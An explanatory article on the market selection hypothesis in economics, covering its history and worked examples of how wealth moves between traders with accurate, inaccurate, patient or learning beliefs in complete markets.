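# The market selection hypothesis: do markets drive out inaccurate and cautious traders?

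## What the market selection hypothesis says

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that traders who misjudge the chances of future events lose money to traders who judge them well, until the accurate traders hold nearly all the wealth and their beliefs set prices. Economists have used it to defend the assumption, made in most of their models, that everyone in a market is rational and well informed. Few economists think this is true of actual people, but if misinformed traders lose their money, the models may still get prices right, at least in the long run.

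Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, recall coining the name "market selection hypothesis" for research they began in 1981. The argument is thirty years older and was first applied to firms.

### From firms to share prices

In textbooks, a firm maximizes profit by expanding until one more unit would cost as much to make as it would bring in. In 1939 the economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on full cost. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, notes that some historians place Alchian (1950), *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, at the tail end of the dispute that followed. Alchian argued that economists don't need to assume that managers calculate how to maximize profit, because firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers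 intended.

Alchian imagines travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads when only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although none of the travelers know. If the gasoline is moved to another road, the traffic pattern changes even though no traveler changes course.

Alchian's claim is weaker than the one economists later drew from it. He argued that a surviving firm only has to outperform its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. The firm may also just be lucky. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, so a firm's long survival is poor evidence of foresight.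 He added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful people who gather facts.

Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that where competition is active, firms must be at or near the optimum, not just better than their rivals, to earn enough to survive. Economists can therefore make predictions as if every firm knew how to maximize its long-run profit. Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953. He argued that a business that acts as a profit maximizer would, whether from habit or by chance, prospers and gains the means to expand, while one that does not loses resources and survives only as long as outsiders put money in. The passage became so well known that people often credit Friedman with the whole idea, which Blume and Easley consider a mistake.

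Paul Cootner applied the same reasoning to the stock market in 1964. If some traders forecast share prices consistently better than the rest, they accumulate wealth, their forecasts have more influence on the price, and the price moves closer to the true value. This is the full hypothesis. The other paper economists usually cite here, Fama's *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices* (1965), is less explicit. Fama argued that sophisticated traders sell a share when its price rises above its intrinsic value, and that enough of them with enough money can stop a bubble before it gets under way. Unlike Cootner, he did not explain how these traders got their money. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, call Fama's reasoning a selection argument "at least indirectly", which seems fair.

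### Two claims and an objection

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) separate two claims in the argument about firms. The first is that competition drives out firms that do not maximize profit. The second is that the remaining economy behaves like the textbook economy, in which every firm maximized profit from the start.

Tjalling Koopmans attacked the second claim in 1957. If natural selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, he wrote, then economists "should postulate that basis itself". They should model how firms grow and die, and derive the outcome of selection instead of assuming it.

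Blume and Easley showed that Koopmans's complaint matters by building the sort of model he asked for. Their firms cannot borrow and must buy inputs out of retained earnings. Under reasonable conditions, the profit maximizers do drive out the others. But as the survivors grow, their output changes, which changes prices and therefore the firms' relative profitability. In some of their examples, the economy cycles forever and never reaches the textbook equilibrium that economists wanted selection to justify, even though selection favors the profit maximizers.

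The claim about weeding out has its own difficulties. In a 1999 paper that Blume and Easley discuss, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that maximize the expected discounted value of their dividends. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain reserve, because beyond that point its owners prefer the cash. A run of losses long enough to exhaust that reserve will eventually occur. Firms that pay out less have some chance of lasting forever. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, also pointed out that a firm with market power can sacrifice some profit in a way that hurts its profit-maximizing rivals more than itself.

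Applied to traders, the hypothesis is that inaccurate traders lose their wealth and that prices therefore come to reflect accurate beliefs. *Market selection* (2020) also separates punishing poor forecasters from eliminating the effect of their beliefs on prices. The step from the first claim to the second needs checking, as an example with a very small market shows.

### A market in two kinds of weather

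Suppose each season is either wet or dry, and 60 percent are wet, with no pattern to the sequence. Two people, Ada and Ben, trade on the weather. The rules below come from an example by Blume and Easley, but the numbers are only for illustration.

Each trader in such a model has some wealth, a belief, a discount factor and an attitude to risk. A trader's belief is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible events. For example, Ada correctly believes that the probability of a wet season is 0.6, while Ben believes it is 0.4. Ben is an inaccurate trader because his probabilities differ from the true ones and continue to differ over time.

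They trade Arrow securities, claims that pay one unit if a given event occurs and nothing otherwise. One claim pays if the season is wet and the other if it is dry. Economists call this market complete because traders can bet for or against every possible event.

The discount factor is the weight a trader gives to next season's utility relative to this season's. At 0.95, Ada and Ben each consume 5 percent of their wealth every season and invest the rest. Risk aversion is a trader's willingness to accept a lower average payoff in exchange for a safer one. Ada and Ben both have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Traders with this utility divide their investment in proportion to the probabilities they assign, so Ada puts 60 percent of hers into wet claims and Ben puts 40 percent of his. A more risk-averse trader would even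 out her payoffs across the two kinds of weather, while a less risk-averse one would invest more heavily in whichever claim looked cheap.

Say each starts with half of the total wealth, a wealth share of 0.5. The price of a wet claim is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth share:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50

If the season is wet, Ada's share grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5, to 0.6, and Ben's falls to 0.4. The next wet claim costs 0.52, a little closer to the truth. A dry season would have sent the same amount the other way. But wet seasons are more common. Each one multiplies the ratio of Ada's wealth to Ben's by 1.5, and each dry one divides it by 1.5, so a hundred seasons with the usual 60 wet ones multiply it by 1.5 to the twentieth power, about 3,300. Ada then owns all but a sliver and the price stands at practically 0.60. In the vocabulary of this literature Ben vanishes,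 since his share goes to zero, and Ada dominates, since hers goes to one. A trader survives if her share does not go to zero. (Some authors define these terms by consumption, which here comes to the same thing.)

A price of 0.60 is correct only because the weather in this example does not affect the total amount available to consume. If dry seasons brought famine, people would pay extra for claims that pay in a dry season, as they do for insurance, and the correct price would no longer equal the probability.

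If Ada is replaced by Carl, who thinks the probability of a wet season is 0.7, Carl ends up with nearly all the wealth, because he is wrong too but less wrong than Ben. The price settles at 0.70. Wealth has moved to the more accurate trader, as the hypothesis requires, but the price is still wrong because trading only moves wealth among the traders present, and none of them has the right probability. Patience also matters, since Ben's wealth could outgrow Ada's despite his error if he saved a large enough fraction of it. Blume and Easley measure this trade-off between patience and accuracy with a "survival index".

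Traders in this market do not learn from each other. Alchian had given imitation a large role, with firms copying whatever seemed to work for others. Blume and Easley deliberately leave it out, partly because they expect money in a developed financial market to move between traders much faster than traders revise their beliefs. They concede that the reverse may be true in a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York.

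### Losing share, losing wealth, losing influence

Ben's share, his wealth and his influence on the price all shrink together, but a trader's share can also shrink while her wealth stays the same. For example, a bookmaker with unlimited funds pays double the stake on a correct call of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. One woman bets half of her money on heads and half on tails at every toss, so she always gets back what she staked. Her neighbor bets 60 percent of his money on heads and 40 percent on tails. His wealth rises by a fifth on heads and falls by a fifth on tails, which compounds to about 2 percent growth per toss. Her share of their combined wealth goes to zero, but it would be odd to say that the market "eliminates" her, because she never loses any money. She is a cautious trader, one who puts less at risk than the rule with the fastest long-run growth would (the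 Kelly rule, which the neighbor follows here).

A trader's influence on prices also may not match her wealth. Blume and Easley describe a 2008 model by Scott Condie in which some traders are unsure of the probabilities and plan for the worst probabilities they consider possible. When the economy as a whole carries no risk, such a trader can hold a riskless portfolio indefinitely. She survives but does not trade, so other traders' beliefs set the price. In other models, a trader's beliefs continue to move prices after her share of wealth has shrunk to almost nothing.

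### Why a high average return is not enough

A third bettor at the same coin is sure that heads is the better bet and puts 90 percent of his money on it every time. His money grows by a factor of 1.8 on heads and shrinks to a fifth on tails. His average return is 16 percent per toss, compared with his neighbor's 4 percent, and ten tosses multiply his wealth by 4.4 on average. But after six heads and four tails, the most likely result, he has about 5 percent of his money left. The average is high because a few sequences with unusually many heads produce enormous fortunes. In nearly all the others he is close to broke, and more tosses make this worse.

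Wealth compounds, so its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the return, a point that Blume and Easley credit to the mathematician Leo Breiman. In a coin model much like this one, they show that traders who exaggerate the chance of the more likely side earn higher expected returns than traders with correct beliefs, but their share of wealth still goes to zero. Evidence that some overconfident investors earn more on average therefore does not settle whether they will last.

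### Fixed odds and market odds

The coin bet and the weather market also differ in how the price is set. The bookmaker pays double however rich his customers become, while Ada and Ben trade with each other and their own demand sets the price.

Suppose a lucky run of dry seasons has left Ben with 90 percent of the wealth. The wet claim now costs 0.42, close to what he thinks it is worth, but it pays off 60 percent of the time. Ada buys it at that price, and her share of the wealth grows at a compound rate of almost 7 percent per season. Once she holds 90 percent herself, the price is 0.58, close to the claim's true value, and her growth rate drops below a tenth of a percent. In a market of this kind, an inaccurate trader who gets rich makes his own mistakes more expensive by moving the price toward his own estimate, which cannot happen when prices are fixed.

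In a 1991 paper by Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann, overconfident traders come to dominate a market. Blume and Easley object that the model fixes prices from outside instead of letting the market set them. The objection is a good one, but it does not show that market-set prices always protect accurate traders. In Blume and Easley's own model of firms, price movements kept the economy from settling down.

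Economists have reached four positions on the hypothesis. The first is that trading ruins people with wrong beliefs, whatever their attitude to risk. The second is that wealth goes to whoever follows the rule for saving and investing that makes wealth grow fastest, so a perfectly rational trader with a slower rule can lose to an irrational one. The third, argued by De Long and his colleagues, is that risk-takers survive, specifically noise traders, who act on worthless signals or mistaken confidence as if they had information and may earn more because they bear more risk. The fourth is that the outcome depends on market conditions. Blume and Easley (2010) argue in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* that the hypothesis holds when markets are complete, traders share a discount factor and total consumption stays within bounds, but can fail when markets are incomplete, when consumption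 grows too fast, or when patience and beliefs are correlated.

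## The case that markets eliminate inaccurate traders

The strongest support for the hypothesis comes from theorems about complete markets. The weather market is a simple example. The true probability of a wet season is 0.6, and Ada knows it. This time she trades with Dan, who believes it is 0.5. Both have logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95, and each starts with half the wealth.

### How wealth moves when utility is logarithmic

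Ada has to decide what fraction of her investment, *a*, to put into wet claims. If a wet claim costs *q* and a dry claim costs 1 − *q*, a wet season multiplies her investment by *a*/*q* and a dry one multiplies it by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *q*). Because her utility is logarithmic, she wants to make the average logarithm of these returns as large as possible:

0.6 × log(*a*/*q*) + 0.4 × log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *q*))

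The logarithm of a quotient is a difference, so the prices appear in separate terms that her choice of *a* does not affect. Her best choice is therefore 0.6 at any price. By the same reasoning, Dan always puts half of his investment into wet claims.

Suppose they invest 50 each. The claims pay out 100 in total whatever the weather, so there are 100 wet claims and 100 dry ones. Ada spends 30 on wet claims and Dan spends 25, so the 100 wet claims sell for 55 in total, or 0.55 each. This price is again the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

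Ada's 30 buys her 54.5 wet claims at that price, so after a wet season her wealth share is 0.545. After a dry season it would be 0.444. The general rule is

new share = old share × (probability she gave to what happened ÷ price of the claim on it)

This is also Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A statistician who thinks that either Ada or Dan has the right model of the weather, and gives each a 50 percent chance, would put the chance of a wet first season at 0.55, the same as the price. If the season is wet, she raises the chance that Ada is right to 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.55, or 0.545, the same as Ada's new share. The two calculations agree in every later season and for any number of traders. Blume and Easley therefore call the market a Bayesian learner, although neither Ada nor Dan ever revises their beliefs.

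Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derived the same rule for markets in which people bet on events such as elections. Following the Kelly rule is equivalent to maximizing expected logarithmic utility. They simulated 100 traders who started with equal wealth and held fixed beliefs, chosen at random between 0 and 1, about the probability of an event. The traders bet repeatedly on the event, whose true probability was 0.5. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the share of rounds so far in which the event had occurred. In one run, the event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then the richest traders were those who believed its probability was about two-thirds.

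They also proved a bound that doesn't assume outcomes have a true probability, so it holds even if an adversary picks them. A forecaster's score is the sum, over all rounds, of the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so a lower score is better. The market price's score can exceed a trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the trader's initial wealth share. This is because her share at any later date equals *w* multiplied by *e* to the power of the price's score minus her own, and no share can exceed one. For a trader who starts with 1 percent of the wealth, the gap is at most about 4.6, however many rounds are played.

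### How fast Dan loses

A wet season multiplies the ratio of Ada's wealth to Dan's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and a dry season multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. On average the logarithm of the ratio rises each season by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.0201

This number is Dan's relative entropy, the average log-probability he loses per season by using his own belief instead of the true one. With more kinds of weather, we multiply each kind's true probability by the logarithm of the ratio of its true probability to its believed probability, then add the results. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only for a trader whose beliefs are correct. So no one can gain on Ada on average, and by the law of large numbers Dan's share goes to zero with probability one.

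If Ada and Dan start with equal wealth, the logarithm of their wealth ratio has to rise by ln 99, or 4.6, before Ada has 99 times as much as Dan. At 0.0201 per season, that takes about 228 seasons, and even then there is a 6 percent chance that Dan is richer. Ben, who believed 0.4, would lose to Ada about four times as fast as Dan, because relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the error when errors are small. A trader who believed 0.59 would lose to her very slowly.

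*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) proves that a trader survives in this market only if her cumulative shortfall in log wealth against every rival stays below some fixed limit. If she makes a constant error, however small, her shortfall against a rival with correct beliefs eventually exceeds any such limit. Traders who learn may also fail this condition, because their errors shrink over time but can still add up.

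### The survival index

Most people do not have logarithmic utility, and the rule for updating shares no longer holds exactly when they don't. The general argument starts instead from how traders share risk. In a complete market they go on trading until no rearrangement of consumption could make one of them better off, in her own estimation, without making another worse off. Every such allocation maximizes some weighted sum of the traders' utilities. That puts a condition on what each trader consumes after *t* seasons, for every possible history of the weather:

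weight × (discount factor)^*t* × probability she gave to that history × marginal utility of her consumption = the same number for every trader

Marginal utility is the extra satisfaction from one more unit of consumption, and it falls as consumption rises. If the left side were larger for Ada than for Dan after some history, moving a little consumption from Dan to Ada in that history would raise the weighted sum, so the allocation would not be the best one.

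Dividing Dan's version of the condition by Ada's gives the ratio of his marginal utility to hers. This ratio is the product of a constant, the ratio of their discount factors (hers over his) raised to the power *t*, and the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual history (hers over his). After 100 seasons, 60 of them wet, Ada's probability for that history is about 7.5 times Dan's. After 1,000 seasons, 600 of them wet, it is more than 500 million times his.

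Take logarithms and divide by the number of seasons. The constant shrinks away, and the law of large numbers turns the probabilities into relative entropies. The logarithm of the ratio then grows in the long run at a rate per season of

(log discount factor − relative entropy) for Ada, minus the same quantity for Dan

The quantity in brackets is Blume and Easley's survival index. Ada's is ln 0.95 − 0, or −0.0513. Dan's is −0.0513 − 0.0201, or −0.0714. The difference is 0.0201, as before. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

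Risk aversion affects how a trader bets, but it doesn't enter the index because total consumption is bounded. Since Ada has the higher index, the ratio of Dan's marginal utility to hers grows without bound, so either his rises to infinity or hers falls to zero. Hers can't fall to zero, because she can never consume more than the bounded total. His must therefore rise to infinity, which for the utility functions in these models happens only when his consumption goes to zero. This holds however sharply either trader's marginal utility changes with consumption, so their risk aversion doesn't affect the result. If total consumption could grow forever, Ada's marginal utility could fall to zero, the argument would fail, and risk aversion would matter.

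The ceiling also means that when a trader's share goes to zero, so does the trader's actual consumption. The cautious bettor at the coin toss kept her money intact while her share went to zero, because the total there could grow.

Risk aversion does affect the speed. Economists often measure risk aversion with a coefficient that is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. If Ada and Dan both had a coefficient of 4, they would make smaller bets, and the ratio of their consumption would take about 913 seasons instead of 228 to reach 99 to 1.

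Adding a trader can also change the order in which the losers disappear. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, gives an example with two equally likely states. One trader has logarithmic utility and believes the first state has probability 0.6. The other is more cautious, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 5, and believes the probability is 0.7. If they are alone in the market, the second trader vanishes because his error is larger. If a third trader with correct beliefs joins them, both vanish, but the cautious one loses more slowly despite his larger error. Over a typical pair of periods, his consumption falls by about 3.4 percent and the other's by about 4 percent.

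Massari also proved a 1993 conjecture by Blume and Easley that the comparison with a Bayesian statistician still holds, though more loosely, when utility is not logarithmic. If traders are equally patient, today's price of a claim on a whole future history stays within fixed multiples of the discounted probability the statistician would assign to that history. Prices for single seasons can differ from her forecasts, but the differences do not accumulate without limit.

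### What the theorems say and assume

Blume and Easley (1992) modeled traders who all saved by the same fixed rule. Those who maximized the expected logarithm of their wealth ended up with all the wealth, but if nobody did so, an inaccurate trader could win. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and obtained a result much closer to the original hypothesis. Among traders with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately prosper and the market drives out the rest.

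Sandroni uses a standard model in finance, the Lucas tree economy, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Traders own shares in trees that bear a random amount of fruit, and they cannot store the fruit. At least some of the traders have correct expectations, and only traders with correct expectations survive in the long run.

Blume and Easley extended the result in their 2006 article *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* According to their later handbook chapter, it holds for every efficient allocation in any economy where total consumption is bounded, and therefore for every equilibrium of a complete market. The result doesn't depend on trees, or even on trade. A benevolent planner who allocated consumption efficiently, respecting each person's own beliefs, would also let Dan's consumption dwindle to nothing.

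Blume and Easley explain in their dictionary entry why Dan agrees to this. He is certain that in the long run half of all seasons will be wet, so his model gives zero probability to histories in which 60 percent are wet. He is therefore happy to sell everything he would consume in those histories in return for more consumption in the ones he thinks possible. Ada makes the opposite trade, and the weather then follows one of the histories in which Dan sold his consumption.

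The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Markets are complete, and traders take prices as given instead of trying to influence them.
- There is one consumption good, a finite number of traders who live forever, and a finite number of possible states in each period.
- Each trader maximizes expected utility according to her own beliefs, and discounts the future at a constant rate.
- Utility is a smooth function that always rises with consumption but by less and less, and marginal utility goes to infinity as consumption goes to zero.
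- Every trader receives some income in every period and state. Total income stays between a floor above zero and a fixed ceiling.
- No trader gives zero probability to a history that can happen. (One who did could lose everything at once.)
- The true probabilities do not depend on what traders believe or on who is rich.
- All traders have the same discount factor. Without this, the survival index still determines who vanishes, but accuracy alone does not.
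- At least one trader has correct beliefs.

For prices to equal the true probabilities in the long run, total income must also be the same in every state.

The simple index above also assumes that each season is independent of the last, but this matters less. Blume and Easley handle the case where a wet season makes another more likely by computing relative entropy separately for seasons that follow a wet one and seasons that follow a dry one, then averaging the two, weighted by how often each occurs. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

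Some of the other assumptions matter more than they seem to. Every trader always has an income, even one who vanishes. Dan still receives his income every season, but he has promised nearly all of it to Ada, and the model assumes that he pays. Bankruptcy law can release people from such promises. Markets that are incomplete, for this or other reasons, can give different results.

The argument depends on the number of traders being finite. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) considers a market with infinitely many traders, each a negligible part of the whole. One such trader's consumption can grow without limit relative to where it started, even though total consumption stays bounded, so the step that removed risk aversion fails.

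The assumption that beliefs do not affect the true probabilities rules out many situations in macroeconomics, where expected inflation, for example, helps to determine actual inflation. *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020) gives an example with two possible states and two traders, each of whom assigns probability 0.6 to a different state. The true probability is 0.6 for whichever state the richer trader thinks more likely. The trader who gets ahead early therefore tends to be right afterward, even though neither was the accurate one at the start.

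The 2006 article also contains a mistake. Massari's (2013) *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* gave a counterexample to the article's Theorem 8, a condition for vanishing meant to cover traders who learn and have different discount factors. Massari later explained that the measure of accuracy behind the theorem can mislead only when the gap between two traders' log-probabilities grows more slowly than time. The gap between Ada and Dan grows by 0.0201 every season, so the mistake doesn't affect their case. The condition fails for closer contests, such as those between traders who are both learning.

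### When patience outweighs accuracy

Suppose Dan's discount factor is 0.97 and Ada's is still 0.95. He now consumes 3 percent of his wealth each season and she consumes 5 percent. Their survival indices are

Ada: ln 0.95 − 0 = −0.0513

Dan: ln 0.97 − 0.0201 = −0.0506

Dan wins because his extra saving adds about 0.0208 per season to the growth of his wealth relative to Ada's, slightly more than his mistaken belief takes away. Ada's share of wealth goes to zero although she is right about the weather, and the price of a wet claim converges to 0.50. At a drift of 0.0007 per season, Dan would need about 6,600 seasons to get from equal wealth to 99 to 1, and he would lose if his discount factor were 0.969.

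How serious this problem is for the hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis is used for. Ada made no mistake by consuming early, as she preferred, so the example does not show that accurate beliefs harm the person who holds them. But economists who want to infer that prices are right because inaccurate traders have disappeared need some reason to think that those traders were not also more patient. In this example, a difference of two percentage points in the discount factor was enough to offset an error of ten percentage points about the weather.

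### When nobody is right

If Ada leaves the market, Dan trades with Carl, who believes the probability is 0.7. The two traders are again equally patient, and their errors are equal in size but opposite in direction. While they are equally rich, the price is exactly 0.60, which is correct even though neither of them believes it.

Dan's relative entropy is 0.0201 and Carl's is 0.0226, because overstating the chance of the likelier event produces a slightly higher relative entropy than understating it by the same amount. In the long run Dan takes nearly all the wealth and the price goes to 0.50. The less inaccurate trader has won, as the theorem implies, but the price is less accurate than it was at the start. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that a market which selects the single most accurate trader loses whatever accuracy came from opposite errors canceling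 out.

The drift in Dan's favor is only 0.0024 per season, so luck with the weather outweighs it for tens of thousands of seasons. During that time, either trader may be far ahead, and the price may be almost anywhere between 0.50 and 0.70.

### When traders tie

Two traders may also have the same survival index. If they have the same beliefs too, they do not bet against each other's forecasts, and neither drives the other out. Several traders with correct beliefs and equal patience can therefore share a market indefinitely.

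The outcome is different when tied traders disagree. Suppose the climate changes so that exactly half of all seasons are wet. Ada still believes 0.6 and Ben still believes 0.4, so they are equally wrong. The logarithm of the ratio of her wealth to his now follows a random walk with no drift, like the running score in a game of coin tossing. Both traders survive, but each repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to owning everything and then loses nearly all of it. The price swings between 0.40 and 0.60 and never settles.

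In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied markets with more traders and more kinds of weather. Every trader who ties for the highest index survives if there are at most three kinds of weather, but some of them vanish if there are four or more. The traders at risk are those with beliefs in the middle of the others', meaning that their log-odds are a weighted average of the other traders' log-odds. Such a trader does comparatively well only while the weather stays close to its expected frequencies. When it strays far in any direction, a trader with more extreme beliefs has bet on that direction and pulls ahead of her.

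Whether she survives depends on how often the weather comes back into balance. The deviations follow a random walk with one dimension fewer than the number of states. A random walk in one or two dimensions keeps returning to where it started, but in three or more it eventually stops returning. With two or three states, the trader in the middle therefore keeps recovering, although she has a noticeable share for a shrinking fraction of the time. With four or more, her share falls toward zero. This can happen even if she is the only trader with correct beliefs and is tied with the others only because she is less patient. In that case, prices eventually stop coming close to the true probabilities.

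She keeps recovering against any single rival, but all of them together drive her out. To handle cases like this, Massari compared each trader with the whole market instead of with one rival at a time. When all traders are equally patient, a trader vanishes if and only if her beliefs are less accurate than the forecasts of a Bayesian statistician who starts by giving some weight to every trader's model. When their patience differs, the same test works after multiplying each trader's probabilities by her discount factor once for every period that has passed.

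## Which learning methods survive in a market

Ada, Ben, Carl and Dan never change their beliefs, no matter how much weather they see. Most traders do learn, but one trader can lose nearly all their wealth to another while learning, even if both end up with correct beliefs.

Suppose Erin doesn't know the chance of a wet season but is sure it is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. She starts by giving each a probability of one third and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every season. Her forecast is the average of the three numbers, weighted by their current probabilities, and she invests accordingly. Like Ada, she has logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95.

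Erin's wealth then changes exactly as if she had given Ben, Dan and Ada a third of it each to manage and never moved money between them. Ben's and Dan's portions dwindle relative to Ada's. If Erin and Ada start equally rich, Erin always has at least a third as much as Ada, whatever the weather, and in the long run almost exactly a third. Her ignorance makes her fall behind Ada at the start, but she survives because her share of the total wealth settles at a quarter instead of continuing to shrink.

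The possibilities a trader considers at the start matter a great deal. Being Bayesian does not by itself distinguish one trader from another, because Blume and Easley prove that any rule for turning past weather into forecasts matches Bayesian updating from some set of initial beliefs.

### The cost of estimating more

Fred has no list and thinks the chance of a wet season could be anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at the start. If *k* of the first *t* seasons are wet, his forecast for the next one is (*k* + 1)/(*t* + 2), which is close to the observed frequency. His forecast approaches 0.6, as Erin's does, but more slowly. After *t* seasons it typically misses by about 0.49/√*t*. Relative entropy grows with the square of the error, so in season *t* he loses about 1/(2*t*) in log wealth to Ada. These losses shrink, but their sum grows without limit, like half the logarithm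 of *t*.

If they start equally rich, Ada has about 8 times as much as Fred after 100 typical seasons, 81 times as much after 10,000 and 814 times as much after a million, so Fred's share of the wealth shrinks towards zero. Dan, who is stuck at 0.5, does about as badly as Fred over the first 100 seasons, but after 1,000 seasons Ada is 26 times as rich as Fred and more than 500 million times as rich as Dan.

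A trader with more to estimate falls behind one with less. Blume and Easley (2006) found that markets select among Bayesian traders by the size of the set of models they consider. Suppose each season is dry with probability 0.4, rainy with probability 0.3 and snowy with probability 0.3. Fred is certain, correctly, that rain and snow are equally likely, so he has only one number to estimate. Gwen doesn't assume this, so she has two. Both learn the true probabilities, but if they start equally rich, Fred has about 5 times as much as Gwen after 100 typical seasons and about 50 times as much after 10,000.

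The general rule, from statistics, is that a Bayesian who estimates *d* numbers falls behind someone who knows the truth by about

(*d*/2) × log *t*

in log wealth, plus a random term that doesn't grow. The rule requires that the truth lie inside the range she considers and that her initial beliefs be spread smoothly over it. Divided by *t*, the gap goes to zero. So Fred and Gwen have the same survival index, which measures average losses per season, and the index cannot predict that Gwen vanishes.

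Gwen loses money by allowing for a possibility that turns out not to matter. But if snow were even slightly more likely than rain, Fred could never learn it, and Gwen would eventually hold nearly all the wealth.

### Regret

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos extend the comparison to learning methods from computer science, which don't need a list of models or initial probabilities. They measure each method by its regret, which is how far its log wealth falls short of that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A fixed strategy divides investment among the claims in the same proportions every period.

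Suppose 63 of the first 100 seasons are wet. The best fixed strategy would have been to put 63 percent into wet claims, which nobody could have known in advance. Ada, at 60 percent, has a regret of 0.19, and Dan, at 50 percent, has a regret of 3.42. The difference is 3.23, and *e* to the power of 3.23 is about 25, so Ada is about 25 times as rich as Dan if they started with equal wealth. The same calculation works at any date and for any two traders, because both face the same prices and the same hindsight benchmark, which cancel when we subtract one regret from the other.

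In these terms, their survival theorem is that a trader survives if and only if her regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some constant. If the difference grows without limit, she vanishes. Learning methods that pick a single asset each period fail at once, because they repeatedly put no money on outcomes that can happen.

Computer scientists call a method "no-regret" if its regret per period goes to zero for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. Simple methods keep total regret over *T* periods to the order of √*T*. Better ones keep it to the order of log *T*, which computer scientists would normally consider very good. Over a million periods, √*T* is 1,000 and log *T* is about 14.

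With two kinds of weather, Ada's expected regret stays at about one half however long the market runs, and Erin's can exceed Ada's by at most log 3, or about 1.1. A Bayesian with a finite list that includes the truth therefore has bounded regret, and she drives out any rival whose regret keeps growing, even logarithmically. Fred is such a rival, even though, as Easley and colleagues point out, a Bayesian who spreads his beliefs over a continuous range is running a standard no-regret algorithm. After 10,000 typical seasons, Erin is about 27 times as rich as Fred.

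The theorem also applies when both traders are no-regret learners. If one has a regret of log *T* and the other of 2 log *T*, the second's share of wealth goes to zero, although most analyses of algorithms would treat the two as equally good. With a logarithmic gap like this, the trader's relative wealth shrinks as a power of time, which is much slower than the exponential decline caused by a constant error.

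Easley and colleagues illustrate this with simulated markets in which one of two outcomes has probability 0.7. In one market, a Bayesian competes with a learner using UCB (upper confidence bound), a no-regret method that tries out models and favors those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Both have the same three models, including the correct one, and the Bayesian drives the UCB learner out.

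In another, two Bayesians start equally rich, one with three models and the other with the same three plus a fourth. They coexist, as the theorem requires. By the reasoning that gave Erin a third of Ada's wealth, the Bayesian with three models should end up with four sevenths of their combined wealth and the other with three sevenths. The extra model costs its owner a fixed amount, whereas Gwen's extra parameter cost her more every season. When two UCB learners use the same two lists of models, the shorter list helps only at the start, and they end up with roughly equal wealth.

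### What small errors cost

Erin's success depends on having exactly 0.6 on her list. A Bayesian whose list omits the true model settles on the listed model closest to it in relative entropy. Her regret then grows in proportion to time, so her share of wealth falls to zero against any no-regret learner.

This can happen even if her first forecast is exactly right. If she starts with only 0.5 and 0.7 on her list, equally weighted, the weights shift just as wealth did between Dan and Carl, and she ends up certain of 0.5.

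Easley and colleagues estimate how long a slightly wrong trader can expect to hold more than half the wealth against a single rival. When there are two outcomes, her error *e* is the gap between her probability and the true one. She loses at least 2*e*² in log wealth per period, so her lead ends around the time her total loss exceeds the rival's regret.

Suppose Hal has settled on 0.61 when the truth is 0.6. With this error of 0.01, he loses about 0.00021 per season. The last column is a calculation for the weather market, with Hal and his rival starting equally rich.

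| Rival's regret | Order of the survival time | That order when *e* = 0.01 | Seasons before Hal loses his lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/*e*² | 10,000 | About 5,200, against Erin |
| Grows like log *T* | 1/*e*³ | 1 million | About 20,000, against Fred |
| Grows like √*T* | 1/*e*⁴ | 100 million | About 23 million, if regret equals √*T* |

Random variation in the weather can change the first figure by thousands of seasons. The 1/*e*³ bound for logarithmic regret is loose. Solving the equation directly gives a time of order (1/*e*²) × log(1/*e*), which is much shorter when the error is small. Hal's 20,000 seasons against Fred fit this estimate better.

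Hal does well for so long because he is nearly right from the start, while Fred loses wealth as he learns what the weather is like. A simulation of a million periods shows the same pattern with a larger error. The true probability is again 0.7. The closest model on the Bayesian's list is 0.8, while a UCB learner's list includes 0.7. During the first 10,000 periods, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time. In the second half of the run, the UCB learner held almost all of it almost all the time.

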